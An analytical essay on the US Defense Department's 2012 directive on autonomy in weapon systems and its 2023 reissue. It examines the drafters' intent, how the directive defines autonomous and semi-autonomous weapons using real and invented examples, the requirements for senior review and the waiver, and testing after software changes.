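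In 2023, Scharre listed several things the drafters had left out. The 2012 text did not define "formal development" or "fielding", the two points at which a weapon needed approval. It also did not define a "specific target group", which he wrote had caused "considerable confusion" about how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon could have. The purchasing process did not require program managers to check whether a weapon needed senior approval. The directive also did not specify where to send a request, and Scharre told Breaking Defense that it wasn't clear "who do I talk to".

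Vague wording often helps offices agree, and some of these gaps may have started that way. That is less likely for the missing address, since no office stood to gain much from a review that nobody knew how to start. More likely, the drafters were designing a process that no weapon had yet gone through and did not foresee the practical questions. The missing check in the purchasing process could have either explanation. Adding one would have meant changing the acquisition office's rules, which the policy office could not do alone, but Carter could have ordered the change, as the 2023 reissue did.

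Scharre is a more believable witness because he readily lists the faults in his own work, but he can still get details wrong. At one point in the commentary he names the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs as one of the three approvers under the 2012 directive. The directive names the chairman, as he correctly says later.

### Whether they meant to permit, restrain or clarify

In his book, Scharre compares the policy to traffic lights. Developers had a "green light" to go ahead with weapons exempt from senior approval, such as homing munitions, the Navy's Aegis ship defenses and radar jammers, if they used autonomy in ways "consistent with existing practices". Anything new got a "yellow light", meaning it needed senior approval. There was no red light, and he writes that the directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons or say whether the department would ever approve one.

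The traffic-light comparison is Scharre's and came later, but it matches the text closely. By his account, the directive was mainly meant to make clear that people building familiar weapons could carry on and that people with new ideas needed permission. His 2019 remark to C4ISRNET about the review process fits this account.

The drafters also wanted some restraint. Scharre describes the directive's aim of reducing failures as minimizing "the chances of armed robots running amok". Without senior approval, supervised weapons could defend only crewed platforms and installations. In his 2023 commentary, Scharre writes that this rule kept people physically close to the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The reissue dropped that condition.

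Carter's recollections suggest more restraint. He wrote that when people asked him, as secretary of defense from 2015 to 2017, whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons, he answered that the department would not use "truly autonomous systems in the application of lethal force". The directive contains no such promise. Carter gave that answer in a later job and did not define "truly autonomous", so it is poor evidence of what the drafters had agreed in 2012. The directive does address his worry about blaming the machine, in paragraph 4.b on the duties of the people who use these weapons.

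Frank Kendall, who headed the acquisition office when Carter signed, took neither position. When Scharre later asked him whether the Pentagon would let a machine make the decision if a human had no time to, Kendall answered, "I don't think we've decided that yet." He was one of the three officials whose approval such a weapon would have needed, so if he knew of no decision, the offices probably had not settled the matter privately in 2012.

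Scharre's own opinions don't suggest that he was trying to permit fully autonomous weapons by stealth. In Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of* (2021), an interview for a German military university, he said that their benefits were "probably overstated". His interviewer quoted his doctoral thesis, in which he wrote that all states would be better off without them. But he did not expect the great powers to accept a binding ban. He preferred to define such weapons by what they do, which is search for and select targets, and thought it "largely a fruitless exercise" to define them by how intelligent they are. The 2012 directive takes the same approach. He may have brought that view to the directive, or he may equally have formed it while drafting.

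The evidence suggests that the drafters mainly wanted to clarify policy and were cautious about anything new. They left later officials free to approve or reject it.

### The two-day gap

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* on Monday 19 November 2012. Carter signed the directive two days later, on the day before Thanksgiving. People connected the two at once. *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (Wittes, 2012), posted on the legal blog Lawfare on 27 November, introduced the directive by referring to the argument that the report had started on the blog. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) also remarked on the timing.

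The report came too late to have prompted the policy, but the Pentagon could still have released the directive in response to it. A finished directive can wait for a deputy secretary's signature, and Carter could have signed it that week because he knew reporters would soon ask about killer robots. Officials may also have heard in advance that the report was coming.

Nothing public shows that they acted on it. The updated reference list suggests that the document was in its final stages that autumn anyway, and it already contained a clause clearing it for public release. The day before Thanksgiving would also have been an odd time to issue a rebuttal, since few people would have read it then. The Federation of American Scientists, which follows government documents closely, noted the directive the following week. The timing was probably a coincidence, although Carter's office diary or the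 department's emails from that November could still show otherwise.

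## What counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive?

The 2012 directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if its computer selects the target and semi-autonomous if a person does. The weapon's intelligence, mobility and destructive power don't affect its classification. Most weapons are easy to classify, but missiles that search for a target someone chose in advance are harder. Critics have long argued that the semi-autonomous category includes weapons that hunt for targets on their own.

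### The glossary

Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" by itself after someone has activated it, with no more input from an operator. Selecting means determining that the weapon is to engage an individual target or a specific group of targets, and engaging means attacking. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.

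In a semi-autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, the computer may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operators, prioritize selected targets, choose when to fire, and steer the munition at the end of its flight. People must keep control over the decision to select targets. For example, a tank's computer could find an enemy vehicle, recognize the model, recommend an attack and time the shot, and the tank would still be semi-autonomous as long as the gunner had to choose that vehicle.

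Supervised weapons count as autonomous under the directive because they select targets and attack without waiting for anyone to agree. Supervision only gives people a chance to stop the attack. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, read the directive six days after Carter signed it. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) noted that a weapon with a human "on the loop" gets the same status as one with the human out of the loop, and called this "a conservative (good) policy". If supervised weapons had formed a separate category, a manufacturer could have avoided the autonomous label by adding a stop button. Supervision still affects whether a weapon needs senior approval.

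### Defining autonomy by what the machine does

Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting, defended the directive's approach in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), written with Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later oversaw the 2023 reissue. They argued that people use the word "autonomy" to refer to a machine's relationship with its operator, its complexity, or the task it performs. These vary independently. A thermostat runs all day unsupervised but can do very little. A land mine and a toaster both work by simple switches and need no help once set, but their tasks are so different that nobody would regulate them in the same way.

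They concluded that it is "meaningless" to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. For weapons, the task they cared about was selecting and engaging specific targets. A machine can do other tasks by itself, such as avoiding obstacles or changing its route, without being an autonomous weapon.

CSIS described the definition in 2026 as "functional, not physical", meaning that it depends on the human's role in targeting and not on what the system is made of, so some of its results look odd. A missile could use machine learning to recognize the exact tank a soldier had picked and still be semi-autonomous, while a much cruder weapon that attacks any radar it finds is autonomous. A drone that flies itself for hours is not autonomous under the definition if it waits for an operator to choose the target, although a gun bolted to a border post can be. The weapon doesn't have to be lethal,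 so an electronic jammer that selects which enemy radar to jam also fits the definition.

Scharre and Horowitz gave two main reasons for drawing the line at target selection. That line matched the common belief that autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions, did not exist yet. It also captured what people found chilling about them, the idea of a robot deciding by itself whom to kill. They thought any definition covering "wide swathes of existing weapons" was almost certainly wrong.

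The second reason is better than the first, because familiar weapons could have been autonomous all along without anyone using the word, and a definition that leaves them out is convenient for the armed forces that own them. Scharre and Horowitz did not claim that their distinction measured danger. They pointed out that a stationary weapon poses a different risk from a mobile one, that the seabed has fewer civilians than a city, and that a malfunctioning bomber can do more harm than a machine gun.

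### Five weapons

The table shows how the 2012 definitions apply to five real types of weapon.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone with a laser-guided missile | The drone's crew | Semi-autonomous, though the missile itself is outside the directive |
| Missile that locks on after launch | The person who fires it | Semi-autonomous, if the crew follows suitable procedures |
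| Phalanx ship defense gun in automatic mode | The gun's computer | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Israeli Harpy | The Harpy's computer | Autonomous, without supervision |
| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | Disputed | Semi-autonomous, according to the Pentagon |

The crew of a remotely piloted drone, who may be thousands of miles away, choose a target on video from its cameras and point a laser at it. After launch, the missile steers toward the reflected laser light, so a person guides it until it hits. The directive therefore excludes the missile as a manually guided munition, but it still covers the drone as an armed platform. Human Rights Watch uses remotely operated armed drones as its example of semi-autonomous weapons. That is right for a drone whose software tracks targets or points them out. A drone without such software may have no autonomy to classify, but this makes little practical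 difference because neither kind would need senior approval.

A missile that locks on after launch is harder to classify. Its seeker, the sensor that guides it to the target, often cannot detect anything at the distance from which the crew fires. In air combat, Scharre and Horowitz write, a fighter pilot may never see the enemy aircraft and instead relies on radar data, the aircraft's altitude and speed, and whether it returns a friendly identification signal. The pilot decides to attack and fires. The missile flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever it finds there that fits its parameters. It may have no data about the particular aircraft the pilot meant to hit.

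On a literal reading, that missile selects its target. The drafters nevertheless classed such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that they rely on "TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). These must make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" (the area it can search) are those a human operator has selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile. Two identical missiles could be classified differently if one crew fired at an aircraft it had identified and the other fired into a busy patch of sky without identifying a target.

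The glossary doesn't specify how high the probability has to be. A crew might follow every procedure and still hit an airliner that had strayed into the basket. Under the directive, this would be an unintended engagement, and the missile would still be semi-autonomous.

Scharre and Horowitz argued that the physical limits of homing weapons usually make crews find a target before they fire. They traced these weapons back to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 meters before two underwater microphones began steering it toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews located a ship before launching a Wren, because a torpedo that found no target was wasted. The microphones then corrected the crew's aim.

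Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that many American warships carry as a last defense against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar detects approaching objects, and its computer aims and fires the gun at any whose movement fits the criteria for a threat. Nobody selects the particular missile, so the gun is autonomous in this mode. Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, treats close-in defenses like this one as human-supervised because the crew has an override switch. If the crew switches to a mode in which a person must choose the target, the gun becomes semi-autonomous.

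The supervision may achieve little in the time available. A missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers two kilometers in about seven seconds. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledged that the operators of such defenses may be unable to prevent a mistaken engagement and can only stop the system before the next one. This is hard to reconcile with the glossary, which requires operators to be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, because one mistaken burst could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. When Scharre and Horowitz rewrote the definition in 2015, they required only that operators be able to monitor the weapon and halt it if necessary, but the 2023 reissue of the directive kept the older wording.

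The Israeli Harpy is a small, propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead. Its operators launch it toward an area where they expect enemy radars. It flies a search pattern, and when it detects a radar signal that meets its criteria, it dives into the source and explodes. The operators know what kind of target it will attack but not which one. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the operators cannot watch or stop it.

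The Harpy's sensor need not be any cleverer than a homing missile's. The difference is in how long it can search. Scharre and Horowitz compared it with HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars:

| | Harpy | HARM |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 500 km | 90 km |
| Top speed | 185 km/h | Over 1,200 km/h |
| Time in the air | At least 2.7 hours | About 4.5 minutes |

A HARM fired without a known target would almost certainly run out of fuel before it found one. The Harpy can stay in the air some 36 times as long, so it has time to search. This is a good argument for treating the two differently, although it makes the difference a matter of degree. Tan is slightly more cautious and calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous. A commander could, after all, use one much like a HARM by sending it against a single radar whose position was already known.

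Israel built the Harpy, so the directive never governed it, but the US Navy had a comparable weapon in the 1980s, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for ships. The Navy retired it in the 1990s. The United States also experimented with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile that would have circled over a battlefield looking for tanks. According to Gubrud (2015), the program ended in 2005 amid doubts about the missile's reliability, controllability and legality. The drafters therefore had real examples of autonomous weapons to consider in 2012.

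The directive excludes mines without defining them, so it might not have covered one weapon of this kind, the encapsulated torpedo mine. This mine waits underwater until a ship passes, then opens and releases a torpedo that chases the ship. Scharre and Horowitz thought it had more in common with a Harpy than with an ordinary mine, because the torpedo can move. The United States had already retired its version, but Russia and China still had one in service in 2015.

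### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The fifth weapon, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, started a public argument about the definitions. It was about to enter production when Gubrud wrote about it in 2015. A video from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, showed it steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet, picking out one ship from several and planning an approach past the ship's defenses. It did all this without contact with a human, though it might communicate with other missiles.

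At a Pentagon robotics contest in December 2013, Gubrud asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, and got no answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud found it hard to imagine what more the missile would have to do to count as autonomous.

The glossary can support the Pentagon's answer only if operators choose a particular ship or fleet before launch. Steering around threats isn't target selection, and the glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets. It also allows "prioritizing selected targets", which could cover picking one ship from a fleet that a person has already selected. If operators gave the missile only a type of ship and a stretch of sea to search, it would be doing what the old Tomahawk did and would be autonomous. A manufacturer's video doesn't establish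 how the Navy and Air Force would use the missile. The Pentagon's label may well have been correct, but officials did not give the public enough information to check.

### Gubrud's case against the semi-autonomous category

Gubrud's broader complaint was that the "semi-autonomous" category had come to cover weapons that find and identify their own targets. He pointed out that such a weapon may have every technical ability of a fully autonomous one except target selection. An operator can also select the targets before the search begins, and so can send the weapon "on a hunting mission". The directive was strict about autonomous weapons but gave a "green light" to semi-autonomous ones, where he expected most of the new technology to be.

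Gubrud also thought the definition of target selection left too much unexplained. Selection could mean that a commander makes a decision, that an operator enters commands, or that the computer reports some targets and somebody says "Go". The operator might specify a target by its name, type, location, appearance, allegiance or behavior. If the weapon finds a group and can attack only one member, the definition leaves unclear who should choose. Gubrud worried that the Pentagon's answers to such questions would become more permissive as the technology improved.

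Gubrud based this view on how machines recognize targets. An anti-ship missile receives radar echoes and infrared images that change with the weather, the viewing angle and enemy deception. Its computer calculates how well they match stored data. Engineers have to set a score at which the missile attacks, and they can't require certainty because the missile would then never attack. The distant operator may have chosen an enemy cruiser, but whether the missile hits that cruiser or a passenger ship depends on the computer. Gubrud regarded this as a decision by the machine, and so as a partial surrender of human control.

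Scharre and Horowitz disagreed and wanted to keep the word "decision" for people, partly to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will. A person who fires a homing missile has decided which target to attack, and the missile's sensor helps carry out that decision, whereas a person who launches a Harpy has decided only to attack some radar or other. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that if having a seeker made a weapon autonomous, autonomous weapons had existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the discussion was "a lot of fuss for nothing".

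To make this clearer, they proposed new definitions. An autonomous weapon would be one intended to attack specific targets that no human had decided on, and a semi-autonomous weapon one intended to attack only targets that a human had chosen. They also suggested calling the two kinds "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" weapons, which would avoid the word "autonomy". Gubrud replied that the new wording was not official and clarified very little. He said that even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a human only had to nominate the target.

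The joke is a fair reading of the text. The definitions alone would not make a robot autonomous if it had orders to find and kill one named person, because a human would have selected that "individual target", however long the robot searched and however many people it examined on the way. Other parts of the directive would still restrict it, such as the requirement to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended.

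Gubrud preferred a simpler test, which he called "autonomy without mystery". A weapon is autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, whether or not it does what its users wanted. He wrote that a weapon that does what they wanted just "hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". Many existing homing missiles would be autonomous by this test. He did not propose banning them all, and suggested that a treaty could list the acceptable types and set limits on them. It could, for instance, allow defenses against incoming munitions under human supervision and ban hunting weapons like the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile.

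Gubrud's test is easier to apply because it doesn't require working out what an operator intended. But it counts even a 1940s torpedo as autonomous, so almost everything depends on the list of exceptions, which states would have to argue over weapon by weapon. Gubrud accepted this, saying that having a line mattered more than where it was drawn.

Scharre and Horowitz have the better argument about short-range homing weapons. A missile with a few minutes of fuel and a narrow field of view is of little use unless somebody has already found the target. Their argument is weaker for weapons that fly for longer. They noted that a cruise missile can take several hours to reach its target, though those with long flights usually head for a fixed location. If such a missile can also search, the crew can usefully launch it without knowing exactly what they are attacking. The glossary sets no maximum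 search time or area beyond which a homing missile counts as one that hunts for targets.

### The weight on "intended"

The directive's two main definitions differ in that one depends on capability and the other on purpose. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets, and semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to engage only targets that people have selected. A weapon that can choose targets therefore meets both definitions if its users mean it to fire only at targets they have chosen. The glossary has no rule for which definition takes priority.

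In practice, a weapon's purpose seems to determine its classification, because the directive's approval rules also refer to how a weapon is "intended to be used". Scharre and Horowitz removed the mismatch by putting "intended" into both of their definitions. Their version is more consistent, but it makes the classification depend even more on the user's plans.

By 2026 this problem had arisen with real weapons. Tan gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril that can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them supervised autonomous weapons, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Tan concludes that what could be an autonomous weapon is "reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one".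 It could move from one category to the other without changes to the airframe or most of the software.

Critics can reasonably object that intentions are easy to change and hard to observe. Gubrud warned that if a weapon needs a human only to say "Go", its owners could readily modify it to work without that signal. A military under pressure might do so within days, and an outsider inspecting the weapon would not notice the change.

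There are decent arguments for defining autonomy partly by intention. Otherwise the Pentagon would have to treat ordinary homing missiles as autonomous, because their seekers lock on to any suitable target in front of them. Lawyers who review new weapons also consider how their users intend to employ them. And the directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its pre-cleared uses without senior approval, so a change of intention is supposed to lead to a new review. These arguments work fairly well for an internal order, since the Pentagon can find out what its own forces intend, but they would work badly for a treaty, because each state would have to trust the others' descriptions of their plans.

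The 2023 reissue made it harder to avoid senior approval by labelling a weapon semi-autonomous. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. Scharre reads this as clarifying that a weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review, even if it has other modes. But the rule still uses the word "intended", so a hidden ability that nobody officially plans to use could fall outside it.

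### How large can a target group be?

The drafters mentioned groups of targets because a pilot may fire several missiles at several enemy aircraft flying together without deciding which missile should hit which aircraft. The sensor fuzed weapon, an American design, releases small munitions over a column of tanks, and each one homes in on a vehicle. Scharre and Horowitz considered the weapon semi-autonomous because the munitions are in the air so briefly that the crew has to know where the tanks are.

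The 2012 text did not define a "specific target group". Six aircraft in formation would surely qualify. It was less clear whether all the tanks in a valley or every warship of a hostile navy would. With a loose enough reading, an operator could "select" all enemy radars within 500 kilometers, which would make the Harpy semi-autonomous and leave very little in the autonomous category.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) ruled out that reading. It defines a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank. Scharre called this the most significant clarification in the reissue because it helps answer the basic question of what an autonomous weapon is.

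The new definition probably also shows what the Pentagon meant in 2012. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the revision was partly about "clarifying the language" so that people inside and outside the department would understand the directive the same way. The definition also fits how he and Scharre explained the old one in 2015. Still, it can't prove that every program office read the phrase so narrowly during the ten years before the revision.

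The reissue was less helpful on target selection. The 2012 version defined it as the "determination" that a weapon is to engage a target, which sounds like a decision. The new version defines it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". This is closer to identifying potential targets, which a semi-autonomous weapon's computer is allowed to do. The words "for engagement" still distinguish the two, but the reissue doesn't answer Gubrud's question about what the human has to do. It also replaced "human operator" with "operator" throughout, but the meaning is the same because both versions define an operator as a person.

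Tan tested the new definition in July 2026 with a hypothetical attack. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. The formation looks like a clear case of a specific target group, but the tanks have split up to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. Tan asks whether the drones may then search for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, even within their assigned search area.

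A tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour travels ten kilometers in 20 minutes, so tanks that fled in all directions could be anywhere in a circle of over 300 square kilometers. Tanks looking for cover would probably stop much sooner, but the drones' flight time would give them longer to move. Other tanks might be in the same area, including some that had surrendered, had broken down or belonged to friendly forces.

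The answer should depend on whether the drones can identify the tanks that the commander originally selected. If a reconnaissance drone had followed every tank since the formation broke up, the swarm could attack those same tanks, however far apart they were. If the drones could only recognize a model of tank, they could not tell whether a given tank had been in the formation. They would be attacking a type of target within an area, which the 2023 definition rules out for a semi-autonomous weapon. Tan takes a similar but more cautious view, that such a search would "arguably break the chain of human judgment". He adds that it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones' attacks then violated the law of war.

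The design rules suggest a safer way to build the swarm. The 2012 directive required a weapon that could not finish within its intended time to break off or seek human input, and the reissue extended this rule to the intended geographic area. A swarm that arrived to find empty ground could send back pictures and wait for an operator to choose again. If the enemy had jammed its radio link, it would have to give up the attack unless it could still find the tanks it had been sent to destroy. The rule is harder to apply when a commander sets generous limits from the start, such as two hours and the whole valley. The drones would then be within their limits for the entire search, and neither version of the directive specifies how much time or ground is too much for the original selection to still count.

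## Which weapons needed special approval, and what did it involve?

The 2012 directive exempted some autonomous weapons from senior approval and required it for some semi-autonomous ones. Weapons meant for any of the three kinds of use listed in paragraph 4.c went through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process. A weapon meant for any other use fell under paragraph 4.d and needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, once before formal development and again before fielding. As far as the Pentagon has disclosed, no weapon had been through this review by March 2019. The Pentagon has since refused to discuss individual weapons.

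### The three exempt uses

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from special approval, whether or not they are lethal. But those on unmanned platforms, such as drones, must not select new targets if their communications link weakens or fails. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American aircraft that dives into its target, seem to meet this rule. According to Tan, an operator mostly flew them until the final dive, and they could keep chasing a selected target after losing contact.

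Human-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend a manned base, or the manned ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The glossary doesn't define the phrase, but it must cover attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to choose each target. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) gives several examples. The Aegis system on Navy warships can launch interceptor missiles by itself if the crew sets it to. The Army has a land version of the Phalanx gun and was then starting to fit tanks with "active protection systems", which are miniature missile defenses, so the exemption covered new weapons as well as old ones.

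These defensive weapons must not select humans as targets. This rule protects a soldier on foot but not the crew of an aircraft, because the weapon selects the aircraft. Aegis in automatic mode, for example, could shoot down a manned plane. The 2023 reissue replaced the words about humans with "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. Scharre, commenting on the reissue, considered the substance unchanged.

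Autonomous weapons, supervised or not, are exempt from special approval if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force and only to equipment, as a radar jammer does. A gun that picked out people and fired rubber bullets at them would not be exempt, both because rubber bullets are kinetic and because people are not equipment.

Officials consider weapons exempt from the special approval under the ordinary rules and can still reject them. These weapons must also meet the directive's general standard on human judgment, go through its testing and have a legal review.

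### Four invented proposals

The table applies these rules to four imaginary weapons. All four would have needed senior approval in 2012, but a fairly small change to any one would have made it exempt.

| Proposal | Why it needs senior approval | A change that would exempt it |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that patrols an area, finds enemy radars and dives into them | Its computer selects the radars, and the drone destroys them | Replace the warhead with a jammer, or have an operator select a particular radar before launch |
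| A gun at a manned base that fires at attackers on foot while a guard supervises | It selects humans as targets | Let it fire automatically only at drones and rockets, and have the guard select any human target |
| A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at an uncrewed ship, with a supervisor on shore | The exemption covers only manned platforms and bases | Put the gun on a crewed ship |
| A drone that attacks a tank its operator has selected, but looks for another tank if it loses contact | It breaks the rule on lost communications | Program it to attack only the selected tank or return |

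The radar-hunting drone is similar to the Israeli Harpy. A drone with the same airframe and warhead would be exempt from special approval if an operator selected one radar in advance.

The base gun would need senior approval even if the guard could stop it at any moment. The drafters evidently did not think that the chance to intervene was enough to exempt a weapon that targets people from special review. The three officials could still approve the gun, since paragraph 4.d lists no weapons that they must reject.

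The gun on the uncrewed ship seems the least alarming of the four. It would fire only at incoming missiles, and no sailors would be aboard if it went wrong, though nobody would be there to switch it off by hand either. The 2023 reissue exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships from senior approval, as long as they target equipment. This simplified matters for the Navy, but Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* that a drone in enemy territory could be "defending" itself against almost anything. A robot dog carrying supplies, for example, could fight a tank formation it happened to meet. The 2012 text would have required senior approval for the dog's gun.

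The tank-hunting drone is semi-autonomous until the link fails, and then it starts to select its own targets. Whether a program office calls it autonomous or semi-autonomous makes little difference, because paragraph 4.d covers both kinds of weapon when their intended use is outside the exemptions.

### What the three officials had to check

The armed service or agency that wanted the weapon had to submit it for review. Under Enclosure 3, the three officials then had to check five conditions before formal development and six before fielding.

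| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment | The weapon, its interface, its operating methods and its training have demonstrated this, and allow people to use it with care and within the law |
| Time limits | The weapon will finish an engagement in the time its users intend, or else stop or seek human input | No separate condition |
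| Safeguards | The design reduces the chance or the consequences of unintended engagements and loss of control | Sufficient safety features, protection against tampering and information security are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include possible enemy actions | Tests assess the weapon's performance and reliability under those conditions |
| Training | No separate condition | Operators and commanders use adequate training and doctrine to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do |
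| Interface | No separate condition | Trained operators can understand it, follow the system's status, and turn functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The first review is mostly about the weapon's design. For the radar-hunting drone, officials might ask how long it would search and what it would do if it found nothing. Search time would matter a good deal because a Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, by the policy analyst Gregory Allen. The second review, before fielding, is mostly about evidence. Officials would want test results showing whether the drone fell for decoys or ever mistook an airport's radar for a military one.

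Enclosure 3 set no acceptable error rate. The officials had to see plans for testing "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of a mistake, so a large warhead called for stronger evidence than a small one, but they had to judge how much stronger. Read literally, the condition on test results required only that the tests assess the weapon's performance, not that the weapon reach a particular score, though the officials could refuse one that did badly. The 2023 reissue tried to make this less arbitrary by having an under secretary oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

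Allen and Horowitz disagree about how hard the review is to pass. Allen counted all eleven conditions as additional requirements, each needing "considerable evidence", and thought three such senior signatures would not be easy to get. Horowitz, whose office wrote the reissue, called the review a "simple checklist" drawn from existing rules in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), and said any sound weapon should be able to pass it.

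Horowitz is right about most of the content. The conditions on human judgment, time limits, safeguards and interfaces largely repeat paragraph 4.a, which applies to exempt weapons too, and every weapon needs a legal review. But the review is still more than a formality. An exempt weapon's developers have to satisfy the usual purchasing and testing officials. The developers of a radar-hunting drone also have to convince three very busy officials, any one of whom can refuse, and do so again some years later. The directive sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal.

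Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. For a major program, the first review comes before Milestone B, the decision to begin formal development. A laboratory could therefore build a radar-hunting drone and test it on a range without the three officials' approval. Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that even the most advanced American projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still in this experimental stage.

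### The waiver

In "cases of urgent military operational need", the under secretaries and the chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements for senior approval. The deputy secretary cannot waive the legal review. The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

Breaking Defense's 2019 article slightly overstated the waiver's scope by describing it as covering all the restrictions on these weapons except legal review. The directive applies the waiver to the first section of Enclosure 3, so it can remove both approvals and the checks that go with them. The waiver provision does not mention paragraph 4.a or the testing rules in Enclosure 2, so on paper a weapon with a waiver would still need realistic testing and a design that allowed appropriate human judgment. In an emergency, though, the three officials would no longer have to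 confirm that the weapon met these requirements.

The 2012 text joins the officials who may request a waiver with "and", while the reissue uses "or". Scharre concluded that any one of them could now ask without the others' agreement. The waiver clause he reproduces from the reissue also omits the exception for legal review. The omission is odd in a text meant to be clearer, but it probably makes little difference because other Pentagon directives still require the review.

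### Testing after a software change

Enclosure 2 applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they need senior approval. Developers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications, and then test the weapon in realistic conditions. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the weapon does in a complicated environment without being programmed to.

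Any change after the initial operational tests requires at least a regression test, which checks that new software hasn't broken something that used to work. The test must use automated tools where feasible. It must also identify any new "operating state", a description of the system's status at a given moment, and any change in the "state transition matrix", which records which states can lead to which others.

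Suppose a gun defending a base against rockets has four states: standby, searching, tracking and firing. Its radar sometimes loses a rocket behind smoke, and the gun then goes back to searching, which wastes a second or two. An engineer adds a fifth state, "recovering", in which the gun predicts where the rocket will reappear and resumes firing if the radar detects something there.

The regression test would check that the old safety features still prevent the gun from firing toward the control tower and still stop it when the operator tells it to stop. The matrix has grown from 16 entries (four states by four) to 25, so the developers have nine new entries to examine. The most important is the one that lets the gun go from recovering straight to firing without tracking the object first.

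The developers would then have to test the recovering state, including whether the gun would fire at a friendly helicopter that flew out of the smoke where its software predicted a rocket. Because the matrix would have changed, the Pentagon's director of operational testing could also order new operational tests of the whole system. If the engineer had only corrected a misspelled label on the screen, there would be no new states or transitions, and the regression test might be enough.

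This method works best for software whose states engineers can list, and less well for machine learning. If the engineer instead retrained the gun's recognition software on new radar data, the gun could have the same five states and the same matrix as before but classify different objects as rockets. Enclosure 2 would still require testing, because it covers "any further changes", but a regression test could easily miss a new mistake if it didn't include that kind of object.

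Allen raised a related problem in 2022. A weapon that relies on machine learning may need frequent retraining as the enemy changes its equipment, and the directive did not make clear whether each update would need new senior approval. He warned that such a requirement could make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. He suggested that the officials approve the process for producing training data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would need another review. He wrote that car regulators handle software updates in a similar way.

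The reissue partly answered him. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. The reissue also replaced the compulsory regression test with the "best-available" methods, which gives testers more freedom as software changes. But these rules depend on people to carry them out, and the Arms Control Association reported in 2026 that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director of operational testing's office by two-thirds.

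### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In March 2019 a Breaking Defense reporter asked whether secret programs might already include lethal artificial intelligence under the waiver. Elissa Smith, a Pentagon spokesperson, replied, "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

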